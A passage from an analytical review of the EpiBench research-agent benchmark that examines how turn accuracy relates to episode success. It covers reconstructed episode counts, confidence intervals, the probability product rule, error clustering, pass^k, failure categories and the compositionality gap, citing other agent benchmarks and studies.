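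Dong and colleagues stress how far accuracy falls between the earlier turns and the last one, which they take as a sign that agents struggle to combine evidence they have already found. On the hard episodes, accuracy fell steeply for the three strongest models, by 37 points for GPT-5.2, 30 for Kimi K2.5 and 24 for GPT-5 Mini. It fell by 11 points for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. The two Qwen models and GLM-4.5V did about as well on the last question as on the earlier ones, so their problems start well before the last turn.

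Last-turn accuracy does not reliably show which model is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only three points below GPT-5.2 on the last turn, although it got 57% of the earlier questions right and GPT-5.2 got 86%. Qwen3-VL Instruct had the highest last-turn accuracy but completed about one in twelve hard episodes.

Converting the percentages back into episodes gives 224 attempts at hard episodes, across the eight models, in which the agent's last answer was correct. In 159 of those (71%), the agent had got at least one earlier question wrong. This was true for 25 of Gemini's 30 correct last answers and 13 of GPT-5.2's 32.

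This can happen in several ways. The earlier mistake may not change the conclusion, as when the student's agent misread Mosaic's accuracy and still named the right winner. The agent may have the right table in memory even though it answered an earlier question about that table wrongly. It may also guess, since some EpiBench questions are multiple choice, with one or more correct options. With four options, a blind guess on such a question succeeds one time in fifteen, and an agent that can rule out two options has one chance in three.

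Annotators checked that the last question depends on earlier evidence, but this doesn't show that it depends on earlier answers. On the last turn alone, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro score within five points of one another.

### How many episodes lie behind each percentage

Dong and colleagues report 39 easy and 63 hard episodes, but most of the published percentages don't fit those counts. With 63 hard episodes, 18 successes would be 28.57% and 19 would be 30.16%, so no whole number of successes gives GPT-5.2's 29.23%. With 65 hard episodes, 19 successes would be 29.23%, and 32 correct last answers would be 49.23%.

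The same arithmetic works for every model. These counts are inferred from the percentages, and they also reproduce the published averages.

| Model | Easy episodes | Hard episodes | Total | Earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5V | 37 | 65 | 102 | 383 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 65 | 101 | 380 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 65 | 99 | 376 |
| Grok 4.1 | 39 | 63 | 102 | 364 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 40 | 62 | 102 | 368 |
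| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 53 | 49 | 102 | 290 |
| PhD experts | 35 | 59 | 94 | 351 |

Only Grok 4.1's row has all 39 easy and 63 hard episodes that EpiBench describes. GPT-5.2's row is missing one easy episode and Kimi K2.5's is missing three, perhaps because those runs crashed. The missing episodes would make little difference to their scores.

Qwen3-VL Instruct's row is unusual. It includes all 102 episodes, but it lists 16 as easy that Gemini's row lists as hard, and it has 93 fewer earlier turns. Some turns may not have been recorded, and the scoring program may then have classified episodes as easy or hard by their number of recorded turns, which would fit the numbers. Hard episodes average about 4.4 earlier turns in every row, while the average for easy episodes falls from 2.6 in Gemini's row to 1.4 in Qwen3-VL Instruct's. If missing turns did not count as wrong, Qwen3-VL Instruct's scores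 are too high.

Its 8.16% is 4 out of 49, which isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.2's 19 out of 65 because the two models weren't scored on the same set of hard episodes. The scores for all episodes are safer for comparing models, because the episode totals differ by only three between models. Missing turns are still a problem in those scores for both Qwen models and for Grok.

Hard episodes are also longer, averaging 5.4 turns including the last, compared with 3.6 for easy ones in the complete rows. Some of the drop in scores from easy to hard must therefore come from having more questions to get right.

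### How sure the ranking is

A score based on 65 episodes is rough. The usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of episodes. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests with a known true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

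The margin-of-error formula is unreliable for EpiBench's lowest scores. GLM-4.5V completed none of its 65 hard episodes, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never succeed. Qwen3-VL Thinking completed 2 of 62, and its interval runs from below zero to about 8%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

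with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It pulls extreme scores towards the middle, more strongly when *n* is small, and never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. For GLM-4.5V it gives 0 to about 6%. For GPT-5.2's 19 out of 65 it gives about 20% to 41%, and for Kimi K2.5's 17 out of 65, about 17% to 38%.

GPT-5.2 completed two more episodes than Kimi K2.5. Both models presumably attempted the same 65 episodes, so the comparison depends on the episodes where one succeeded and the other failed, not on whether their intervals overlap. In the case most favourable to GPT-5.2, the models differed on only two episodes and GPT-5.2 completed both. If the models were equally good, one or the other would complete both half the time, so this is no evidence that GPT-5.2 is better.

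The results also don't rule out that GPT-5 Mini is as good as GPT-5.2. It completed five fewer hard episodes. If the two models differed on only those five, the chance of a result this one-sided between equal models would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Any other pattern of wins and losses with the same five-episode gap would be weaker evidence of a difference. The differences among the top three models on hard episodes are therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

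The results do show a difference between GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 19 episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded on five. Even if Gemini's five successes all came on episodes where GPT-5.2 failed, equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

Accuracy on the earlier turns is calculated from more answers, 288 for most models on the hard episodes. But each episode contributes four or five of those answers, and an agent that opens the wrong paper may get several wrong together, so they carry less information than 288 unrelated answers would. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even a correction designed for grouped questions gave unreliable intervals when the test was small.

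### What the experts managed

Two experts with PhDs worked through the episodes with the same tools as the agents. They completed 81.36% of the hard episodes, which works out to 48 of 59, with an interval of about 70% to 89%. That entire interval is far above the best model's.

The experts' row covers only 94 episodes. Compared with the complete rows, six hard episodes are missing. Had the experts failed all six, their score would be 74%, so the gaps in the record don't threaten the conclusion. (Their last-turn score of 94.42% on hard episodes is probably a misprint for 94.92%, or 56 out of 59, which is the figure that fits their published average.)

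There were only 18 mistakes in 445 answers, which suggests that the questions are clear and the answer key is mostly right, except perhaps where the experts and the annotators would make the same mistake.

The scoring is so severe that the experts, who got 96% of the questions right, still failed 14 of their 94 episodes (15%). No agent should be expected to score 100%, and one that matched the experts question for question would probably score about 85%.

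Agents are faster than the experts, who needed about 39 hours for the whole test, while GPT-5.2 needed about 10. The advantage is smaller when total time is divided by the number of successful episodes, which gives about 15 minutes per episode for GPT-5.2 and 29 for the experts. In real use, someone would also have to check GPT-5.2's 101 episodes to know which 40 were successful.

Using more tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) did not reliably help. Qwen3-VL Instruct used about 57 million tokens, more than twice GPT-5.2's 23 million, but completed a third as many episodes. Qwen3-VL Instruct therefore used roughly 4.4 million tokens per completed episode, and GPT-5.2 used 0.6 million.

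### GPT-5.2 as author, judge and contestant

GPT-5.2 drafted the episodes, marked all the answers and came first. Each role could have helped it.

Dong and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's marking on a sample of 30% of the answers from all eight models, more than a thousand answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.2 on 98.7% of them, and human judges with PhD-level training, who didn't see GPT-5.2's verdicts, agreed on 100%. All the judges agreed on which episodes passed, so the answers on which Gemini disagreed, about fifteen, must all have been in episodes that failed anyway.

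People rarely agree perfectly when marking takes judgement, so these answers, many of which are a letter or a number, were probably easy to mark. The result wouldn't carry over to a test with long written answers, even with the same judge. The 2026 survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* similarly notes that TaxoBench's human comparison on ten topics is not an estimate for all 72.

As on PaperArena, a check of this kind can't detect a wrong key or a lucky guess.

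A model that both writes a test and marks it may favor itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation and score all three models' translations. On average, each ranked itself first. Claude's advantage was small when it only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations. When Claude also did the scoring, it ranked itself about half a rank higher than the other two models ranked it.

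Those judges had no reference answers, so their marks could depend heavily on taste. EpiBench's judge marks against reference answers, and its verdicts matched the human ones, so favouritism is unlikely to have affected the scores much.

Any advantage from writing the drafts is harder to rule out. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' scores on tests they had generated and on tests written by people, measuring each score relative to the average of all seven. A model that matched the average on the human-written test would score about 10% above average on its own test in mathematics, and about 6% above in language understanding.

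To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one factor at a time. Keeping the human questions and replacing only the answers with the model's own produced most of the effect, about two thirds of it in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the answer key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer is marked correct.

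EpiBench's annotators corrected the answers, which should have removed the largest part of the problem. An advantage could remain from GPT-5.2's choice of topics and its phrasing. In the mathematics tests, that advantage was 4 or 5% of the average score. If the same held for EpiBench, which is a very different kind of test, the advantage would be less than one hard episode.

That might have affected which model came first, since only two episodes separate GPT-5.2 from Kimi K2.5. But it can't explain why GPT-5.2 completed almost four times as many hard episodes as Gemini. Kimi, which had no part in making the test, also came close to GPT-5.2. The lightly edited drafts are mostly easy episodes, so scores on the hard ones should be less affected.

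### Other fields, other agents and newer models

All the papers are about machine learning, where results tables follow similar conventions and authors usually post their papers free online. An agent might do worse in a field such as clinical medicine, where papers are often behind paywalls and report outcomes less uniformly.

All eight models also ran in the same agent program with the same instructions, so the scores reflect both the model and that setup. A model that writes faulty tool calls in this program might do better in another, and companies that sell research agents tune the program and the model together. On AutoResearchBench, two complete products did better than models using a plain search tool, though the sample was small.

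No scores for newer models on Dong and colleagues' EpiBench seem to have appeared by December 2026. Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues (2026) gave the same name to an unrelated test of 106 short tasks in epigenomics, the study of chemical changes to DNA and its packaging that affect which genes are active. The "EpiBench" scores reported for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from the epigenomics test.

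Newer models still have a gap between their turn and episode pass rates on some benchmarks. On *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), where a model builds a user interface and revises it over five turns, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9% of turns and 37.3% of episodes.

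## How much of the gap follows from multiplying probabilities?

GPT-5.2 correctly answered about 80% of the questions in EpiBench's hard episodes but completed only 29% of the episodes. Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, because one wrong answer fails an entire episode of five or six questions.

### The product rule

Suppose an agent answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and a mistake in one turn makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The agent gets the first answer right in a share *p* of episodes, and in a share *p* of those it also gets the second one right, so both are right with probability *p* × *p*. Each further turn multiplies the result by *p* again. An episode of *n* turns therefore succeeds with probability

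*P*(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

At 90% per turn, an agent completes 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of five-turn episodes. At 80% per turn, it completes 33%.

To reach a success rate of *s* on episodes of *n* turns, an agent needs a per-turn accuracy equal to the *n*th root of *s*. For example, to complete 90% of five-turn episodes, it needs 0.9<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 97.9% per turn. That is about one mistake in 48 questions, compared with one in ten for an agent with 90% accuracy per turn.

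Sinha and colleagues solve the same equation for length. Taking logarithms of *s* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup> gives

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent with 80% accuracy per turn has an even chance of completing a chain of about 3 turns. At 90% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 6 to 7 turns, and at 99%, 69 turns. An improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it doubles the length of chain the agent has an even chance of completing, from 34 turns to 69. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

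The rule assumes that accuracy stays the same from turn to turn, that mistakes are independent, and that an agent can't recover from one. Sinha and colleagues treat these as simplifications, and in their experiments error rates rose over the course of a task. EpiBench satisfies the last assumption, because a wrong answer fails the episode even if the agent corrects itself later.

Applying the rule to steps is riskier than applying it to turns. The student's agent could run a useless search, try other keywords and still give the right answer, so a turn can succeed despite a bad step. The number of steps also depends on how well the run goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The number of turns doesn't vary in this way, because the test fixes it in advance.

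### Predicting EpiBench's episode scores

The percentages that Dong and colleagues report for GPT-5.2's hard episodes correspond to 249 correct answers out of 288 on the earlier turns and 32 out of 65 on the last turn. That makes 288/65 = 4.43 earlier turns per episode. The last question is much harder than the others, so its accuracy needs a separate factor:

(249/288)<sup>4.43</sup> × 32/65 = 0.525 × 0.492 = 25.8%.

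GPT-5.2 actually completed 29.2%, which is 19 episodes where the rule predicts about 17. The same calculation for other models and for the human experts gives:

| Hard episodes | Earlier turns right | Last turns right | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 249 of 288 | 32 of 65 | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 229 of 288 | 32 of 65 | 17.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 215 of 288 | 33 of 65 | 13.9% | 21.5% |
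| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 165 of 288 | 30 of 65 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| PhD experts | 250 of 261 | 56 of 59 | 78.5% | 81.4% |

Multiplying probabilities therefore accounts for the whole gap between turn accuracy and episode success, and slightly more. If GPT-5.2 had answered the last question as accurately as the earlier ones, at 86.5%, predicted success would be 45%, so the number of questions alone accounts for about 41 points of the gap. The harder last question accounts for another 20, lowering the prediction to 25.8%. The observed rate is about 3 points higher than that.

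The rule takes GPT-5.2's 49% on the last question as given, so it can't explain why that question is so hard.

The experts' success rate falls in the same way, from 96% on the hard questions to 81% on the episodes. They lead GPT-5.2 by 16 points on questions and 52 points on episodes.

Using GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 79.6% for all 5.43 turns, without the separate factor, treats easy and hard turns alike. This makes the prediction too high, because for a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. The result is 29.0%, almost exactly the observed rate, but this match is a coincidence and not evidence that mistakes are independent. For Kimi K2.5, the same shortcut gives 19.4%, well below the observed 26.2%.

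Using the average length is also an approximation. Under the product rule, removing a turn from an episode raises its predicted success rate more than adding a turn lowers it, so a mix of lengths has a slightly higher predicted rate than episodes that are all of average length. If half the hard episodes were one turn longer than average and half one turn shorter, GPT-5.2's predicted rate would rise from 25.8% to 26.1% and Gemini's from 3.9% to 4.5%, which isn't enough to close the gap for either model.

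Chance could explain some of the difference. If the rule were exactly right, GPT-5.2 would have about a 30% chance of completing 19 or more episodes. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Mini each completed about five more episodes than predicted, and the probability of doing at least that well is roughly 6% for each. Across all eight models, the rule predicts 43 successes on hard episodes, and the models achieved 65. Seven of the eight did better than predicted, and GLM-4.5V, with a prediction close to zero, completed none. The models faced largely the same episodes, so their results aren't independent, but together they suggest that the agents' mistakes cluster.

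### How clustering raises episode success

Under EpiBench's rule, a second mistake in a failed episode does not change the episode's result. For a given number of mistakes, an agent therefore completes more episodes when the mistakes are concentrated in a few episodes than when they are spread across many.

Mistakes can cluster because some episodes are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 95% of turns right in half the episodes and 65% in the other half. Its turn accuracy is 80%, so the product rule predicts 33% success over five turns. But it completes 77% of the easier episodes and 12% of the harder ones, or 44% overall.

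They can also cluster because one mistake leads to another, as when an agent opens the wrong paper.

For two turns, there is an exact formula, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If the turns have accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between getting one right and getting the other right, then

*P*(both right) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

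If an agent has 80% accuracy on each of two turns, it gets both right 64% of the time when the outcomes are uncorrelated, 68% when their correlation is 0.25, and 80% when they are perfectly correlated. A negative correlation lowers the rate below 64%. Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a single coin flip that decides both turns, each with 50% accuracy. If both turns succeed on heads, the episode succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the episode never succeeds. The product rule gives 25% in both cases.

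Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models on tasks of different lengths and found that success fell faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, from which they calculated that it should complete 33% of long ones, but it completed only 22%. They attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more.

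That explanation doesn't work when any mistake fails the task, because the extra mistakes caused by an earlier one all come in episodes that have already failed. Suppose an agent gets turn 1 right 80% of the time. It then gets turn 2 right 80% of the time after a right answer, but only 40% after a wrong one. It completes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of episodes, the same as if a mistake on turn 1 had no effect on turn 2. But its average accuracy on turn 2 falls to 72%, so multiplying the averages for the two turns gives 57.6%, which is too low.

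The drop that Khanal and colleagues found must therefore have another cause, most likely that the steps of long tasks are harder from the start. This fits their data, in which GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Mistakes in earlier subtasks can't have caused those failures.

Multiplying gives the exact success rate for the whole task if each factor is a turn's accuracy in episodes where every earlier answer was right. In the example, that accuracy is 80% on both turns. Published turn scores usually average over all episodes, including those that have already failed.

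### Direct tests of the rule

Lin and colleagues found that successes and failures clustered for both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which software can check every step. The product rule underestimated success beyond the first few steps. In chains of questions, which are closer to a literature review, they found a small correlation in one of four set-ups, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Mistakes may therefore cluster more when agents act on a changing environment than when they answer questions, though the evidence is weak.

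*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test. Its agents send requests to simulated business software, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a record. Each job exists both as a separate task and as part of a chain of up to twenty, so the researchers could compare the product of the single-job pass rates with the pass rate for the whole chain. For chains of two jobs, the predicted and actual pass rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For chains of twenty, multiplication predicted a pass rate of 41.4%, but the actual rate for the 19 models was 74.4%.

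Part of this 33-point difference comes from the scoring. The grader checks only the last job in a chain and the earlier jobs that later ones depend on, so an agent can sometimes pass without completing every job. EpiBench marks every answer, so its smaller difference can't come from unchecked jobs.

The failures were also unevenly spread. The chains of twenty came from nine simulated companies, and agents passed only 4% of runs at one company, 18% at another, and about 92% across the other seven. At the two difficult companies, agents nearly always put the software into the correct final state but then reported an answer that the grader rejected, for instance for a wrong value or a missing field. If agents lost 5% of their runs at every job, their pass rates would be similar across companies.

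Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and company, so differences between companies don't explain the 33 points. They suggest an agent that copes with the early jobs at a company tends to cope with the later ones too. Their data don't show how much of the 33 points comes from this and how much from the lenient scoring.

### What turn scores leave open

The same turn accuracy can go with very different episode success rates, depending on whether mistakes cluster in a few episodes or spread across many. If an agent gives 50 wrong answers across 100 five-turn episodes, its turn accuracy is 90%. Each failed episode contains between one and five wrong answers, so between 10 and 50 episodes fail, and the success rate is between 50% and 90%.

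In general, with turn accuracy *p* and episodes of *n* turns,

1 − *n*(1 − *p*) ≤ *P*(success) ≤ *p*,

where zero replaces the lower limit if it is negative. For five turns at 80% accuracy, the success rate can be anything from 0% to 80%.

The accuracies that Dong and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 on EpiBench's hard episodes are consistent with almost as wide a range of completion rates. GPT-5.2 made 39 mistakes in earlier turns and 33 on the last turn, so it failed at least 33 of the 65 episodes. If all 39 earlier mistakes fell in those 33 episodes, it would have completed the other 32, or 49.2% of the total. If each of the other 32 episodes contained at least one earlier mistake, it would have completed none.

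The experts' scores allow a narrower range of success rates. They gave 14 wrong answers in 59 hard episodes, so they can't have failed more than 14 episodes. Their success rate had to be between 76% and 95%, and it was 81%. Turn accuracy closely determines episode success only when mistakes are rare.

The totals also don't show whether GPT-5.2 does better on the last question when it has made no earlier mistakes. It answered every question correctly in 19 episodes and got the last one right in 13 others despite an earlier mistake. Suppose those 13 episodes contained all 39 earlier mistakes, three in each. Then GPT-5.2 got the last question right in 19 of the 52 episodes without an earlier mistake (37%) and in all 13 of the others. If the 39 mistakes fell in 39 different episodes, the figures are 19 of 26 without an earlier mistake (73%) and 13 of 39 with one (33%). The first case would suggest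 that earlier mistakes do no harm, and the second that they roughly halve the chance of a correct last answer. Results for each episode would settle the question.

### Turn accuracy still ranks the models well

Despite all this freedom, the order of the eight models hardly changes between the two scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *m* is the number of models, it is

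1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

On the hard episodes, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Mini rank first, second and third both on earlier turns and on whole episodes. Qwen3-VL Instruct ranks sixth on earlier turns but fourth on whole episodes, which moves Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 down one place each. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/504 = 0.93. It is also 0.93 for easy and hard episodes together. Without Qwen3-VL Instruct, whose record seems to be missing many turns, the two rankings on the hard episodes are identical.

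Last-turn accuracy is a poorer guide, with a correlation of about 0.75.

Turn accuracy is more misleading about how often a model completes the whole task than about which model is better. GPT-5.2's accuracy on earlier turns is one and a half times Gemini's, but it completes almost four times as many hard episodes. A reader relying on turn scores would pick the better of the two models but would be far too optimistic about trusting either with a whole literature review.

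The correlation is high partly because the chosen models differ so much. Their accuracies on earlier turns range from 29% to 86%, so even a rough measure could separate them. On APIFlow-Bench, where 18 of 19 models passed between 88% and 97% of single jobs, the ranking changes much more between single jobs and chains. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on single jobs, at 96.5%, but twelfth on chains of twenty, at 60%. The chain scores are too imprecise to establish that it is really worse than the leaders, or to confirm the ranking from single jobs.

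### Working backwards from a task score

Many tests report only the score for whole tasks. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, SciAgentBench, in which agents use specialized software tools to solve problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Its 259 tasks contain 1,134 sub-questions, about 4.4 per task, and an agent solves a task only if it answers every sub-question correctly. The best model, GPT-5, solved 41.3% of the tasks.

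Solving the product rule for accuracy per sub-question gives 0.413<sup>1/4.38</sup>, or about 82%. An agent that gets four out of five sub-questions right, as GPT-5.2 did on EpiBench's hard episodes, could therefore receive a score that looks like failure on most of the material.

GPT-5's true accuracy per sub-question could differ from the 82% estimated from whole-task results. It failed about 152 tasks, so it got at least that many of the 1,134 sub-questions wrong, and its accuracy can't be higher than about 87%. If mistakes cluster, a failed task may contain several, and accuracy could be well below 82%. Clustering also makes predictions of whole-task success from turn accuracy too low.

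Neither number is much of a guide to performance on ordinary scientific problems. Shen and colleagues first tested four leading models on about 5,000 candidate tasks and discarded those on which the models averaged more than 50%. This filter, like AutoResearchBench's, lowers the scores by design.

SciAgentBench also shows that models with similar scores on short tasks can score very differently on long ones. On tasks of up to three steps, GPT-5 solved 58.8% and Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct solved 57.1%. On tasks of eight steps or more, GPT-5 solved 34.6% and Qwen3-VL only 4.6%. With 79 of these long tasks, a 30-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The product rule would predict nearly equal scores for the two models on long tasks, since it uses only their accuracy on short tasks.

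### Repeating one task several times

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, another common measure that requires everything to be right. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* separate attempts at the same task. Each attempt starts afresh, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. An EpiBench episode, by contrast, is a single attempt at a chain of linked questions.

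To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *m* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The testers then average over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is much more generous, because it needs only one success in *k* attempts.

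Failures also cluster by task, since some tasks are harder than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks twenty times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts. If every task were equally hard for it, it would succeed on all twenty attempts for about one task in 50,000. It did so for 46.9% of the tasks. It ranked fifth by success on single attempts but second by success on all twenty. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but every time on only 17.6%.

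A success rate based on one attempt per episode can't distinguish between these patterns. GPT-5.2 completed 29% of EpiBench episodes. It may reliably complete the same 19 episodes and always fail the other 46, or it may have a 29% chance on each. In the first case, rerunning a failed review would be useless. In the second, five attempts at an episode would produce at least one fully correct review about 82% of the time.

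*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) runs each of its multi-stage analytical tasks three times and counts a task under pass^3 only if the agent makes every decision correctly in all three runs. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash met this standard on 15 and succeeded in at least one run on 26.

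## Why do agents fail after finding the right evidence?

In EpiBench's hard episodes, GPT-5.2 answered 86% of the earlier questions correctly but only 49% of the last ones, although by then it had usually found the papers it needed. The product rule takes the accuracy of each turn as given, so it can't explain why a turn goes wrong.

Researchers look for the causes in two ways. Some read the records of failed runs and label where each one went wrong. Others change one thing and measure whether the score changes. PaperArena, for example, told agents in advance which tools to use. Labels describe real failures, but they don't show whether the run would have succeeded without the labeled error. An agent that misread a table in turn 2 might have failed in turn 5 anyway. To test whether a cause matters, researchers have to remove or add it and run the agent again.

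### Where EpiBench runs first go wrong

Dong and colleagues gave each failed episode one label for its earliest mistake, using the record of tool calls and a list of the figures and tables each question requires. The right-hand column shows their labels applied to the student's review of Lattice and Mosaic.

| Error | What happens | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent doesn't find the right paper | It opens a different paper about blacked-out squares |
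| Perception | It reaches the right figure or table and misreads it | It takes Mosaic's accuracy from the row for 300 passes |
| Reasoning | It reads everything correctly and draws the wrong conclusion | It has 81.4% for Lattice and 82.0% for Mosaic, and names Lattice as the winner |
| Reading memory | It collected the evidence earlier and fails to reuse it properly | It remembers 82.0% as Lattice's result |
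| Other | It runs out of steps, or a tool breaks | The PDF reader garbles the paper |

The last group made up only about 3% of errors. The mix of other errors varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking failed mostly at retrieval. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, the two strongest models, had larger shares of perception and reasoning errors, and GPT-5.2 also had a relatively high share of memory errors.

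These percentages are shares of each model's failures and must add up to 100%, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 has a worse memory than Gemini. Suppose an agent fails 60 episodes, 40 because of retrieval and 20 because of perception. An improved version avoids 30 of the retrieval failures and completes those episodes. Perception now accounts for 20 of 30 failures instead of 20 of 60, so its share has doubled even though the agent misreads the same number of tables.

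Labelling only the earliest mistake adds to this effect. If Gemini opens the wrong paper in turn 1, the episode counts as a retrieval failure, and nobody learns whether Gemini would have misread the right paper. Dong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has more memory errors because it more often reaches the turns that depend on memory.

The labels suggest that most of the strongest models' failed episodes would still fail with better search alone. They don't show how many episodes an agent would complete if it stopped misreading figures.

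### What happened when agents got their tools back

EpiBench normally switches off the tools for the last turn. Dong and colleagues also ran the test with the tools left on, and both last-turn accuracy and episode success rose substantially. The models and questions were the same in both versions, so the result is evidence that many last-turn failures happen because the agent can't go back to the papers.

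Several explanations are still possible. The agent may never have extracted the figure it needs, because no earlier question required a close look at it. It may have the figure in memory, among dozens of other results, and pick the wrong one. Or it may benefit from more working time, since the no-tools turn asks for a direct answer while a normal turn allows up to ten steps.

Dong and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think the main difficulty is selecting and lining up figures and tables from memory, but confirming this would take a further experiment.

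A tester could give the agent exactly the required figures and tables on the last turn and keep the tools off. Accuracy close to the experts' 95% would then mean that the agent has trouble finding and keeping evidence, while accuracy still near 50% would mean that it has trouble combining the evidence.

The result also makes it less clear that combining evidence is harder than finding it. An agent that answers correctly once it can reopen the papers is able to make the comparison. The failures that remained with the tools on are better evidence that agents have trouble combining what they find.

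In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues removed the tool that searches for passages within a paper. The effects were smaller and varied by model. Text search probably isn't what limits the agents, which makes sense for questions about figures and tables. But the agents still had the PDF reader, which returns the whole text, so they could often make up for the missing tool.

### The compositionality gap

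The idea that a model can know separate facts but fail to combine them is older than research agents. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that combine two facts, many of them about celebrities. The models often knew both facts but still got the combined question wrong, which Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. In one of its tasks, the model must give the birth year of a book's author. A model might know that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* and that she was born in 1775, but give the wrong year when the question mentions only *Emma*.

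That paper measures the gap as the share of examples where the model gets both parts right and the combination wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) describe it as the difference between the success rate on the combined task and the product of the success rates on its parts. The two measures can give different values. Suppose a model gets the first fact right on 80% of examples, the second on 90%, both on 75%, and the combined question on 50%. The gap is then at least 25% of examples by the first measure and 22 percentage points by the second, because 0.8 × 0.9 is 72%, and 72% minus 50% is 22 points.

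The first definition roughly fits EpiBench if we treat the earlier questions as the parts and the last question as the combination. GPT-5.2's totals on the hard episodes imply that it answered every earlier question correctly but got the last one wrong in at least 7 and at most 33 of the 65 episodes, so its gap is between 11% and 51%. The fit is only rough because the last question can depend on details of a figure that no earlier question asked about.

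A model that answers the question about *Emma* directly also has to combine the facts without writing anything down, whereas an agent can write out each step. Writing out the steps helps a great deal with simple operations. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked for the sum of the numbers for several words at once. When they had to answer immediately, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed with more than six words. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy.

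Dong and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes wherever they existed, but the models still had trouble with the last question. The number of facts to combine is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. It seems more likely that the models choose the wrong facts or misread them from a picture.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong answer can harm later answers in two ways. The agent may reuse the wrong value, as the student's agent did when it compared 81.4 with 83.1. It may also become more likely to make unrelated mistakes just because its record contains earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested for the second effect, which they call self-conditioning.

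The first experiment gave each model a list of words and numbers, then named one word per turn and asked the model to keep a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan, because the list was in front of it and each turn named the word to look up. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the product rule, its average accuracy per turn had dropped to about 95% or lower.

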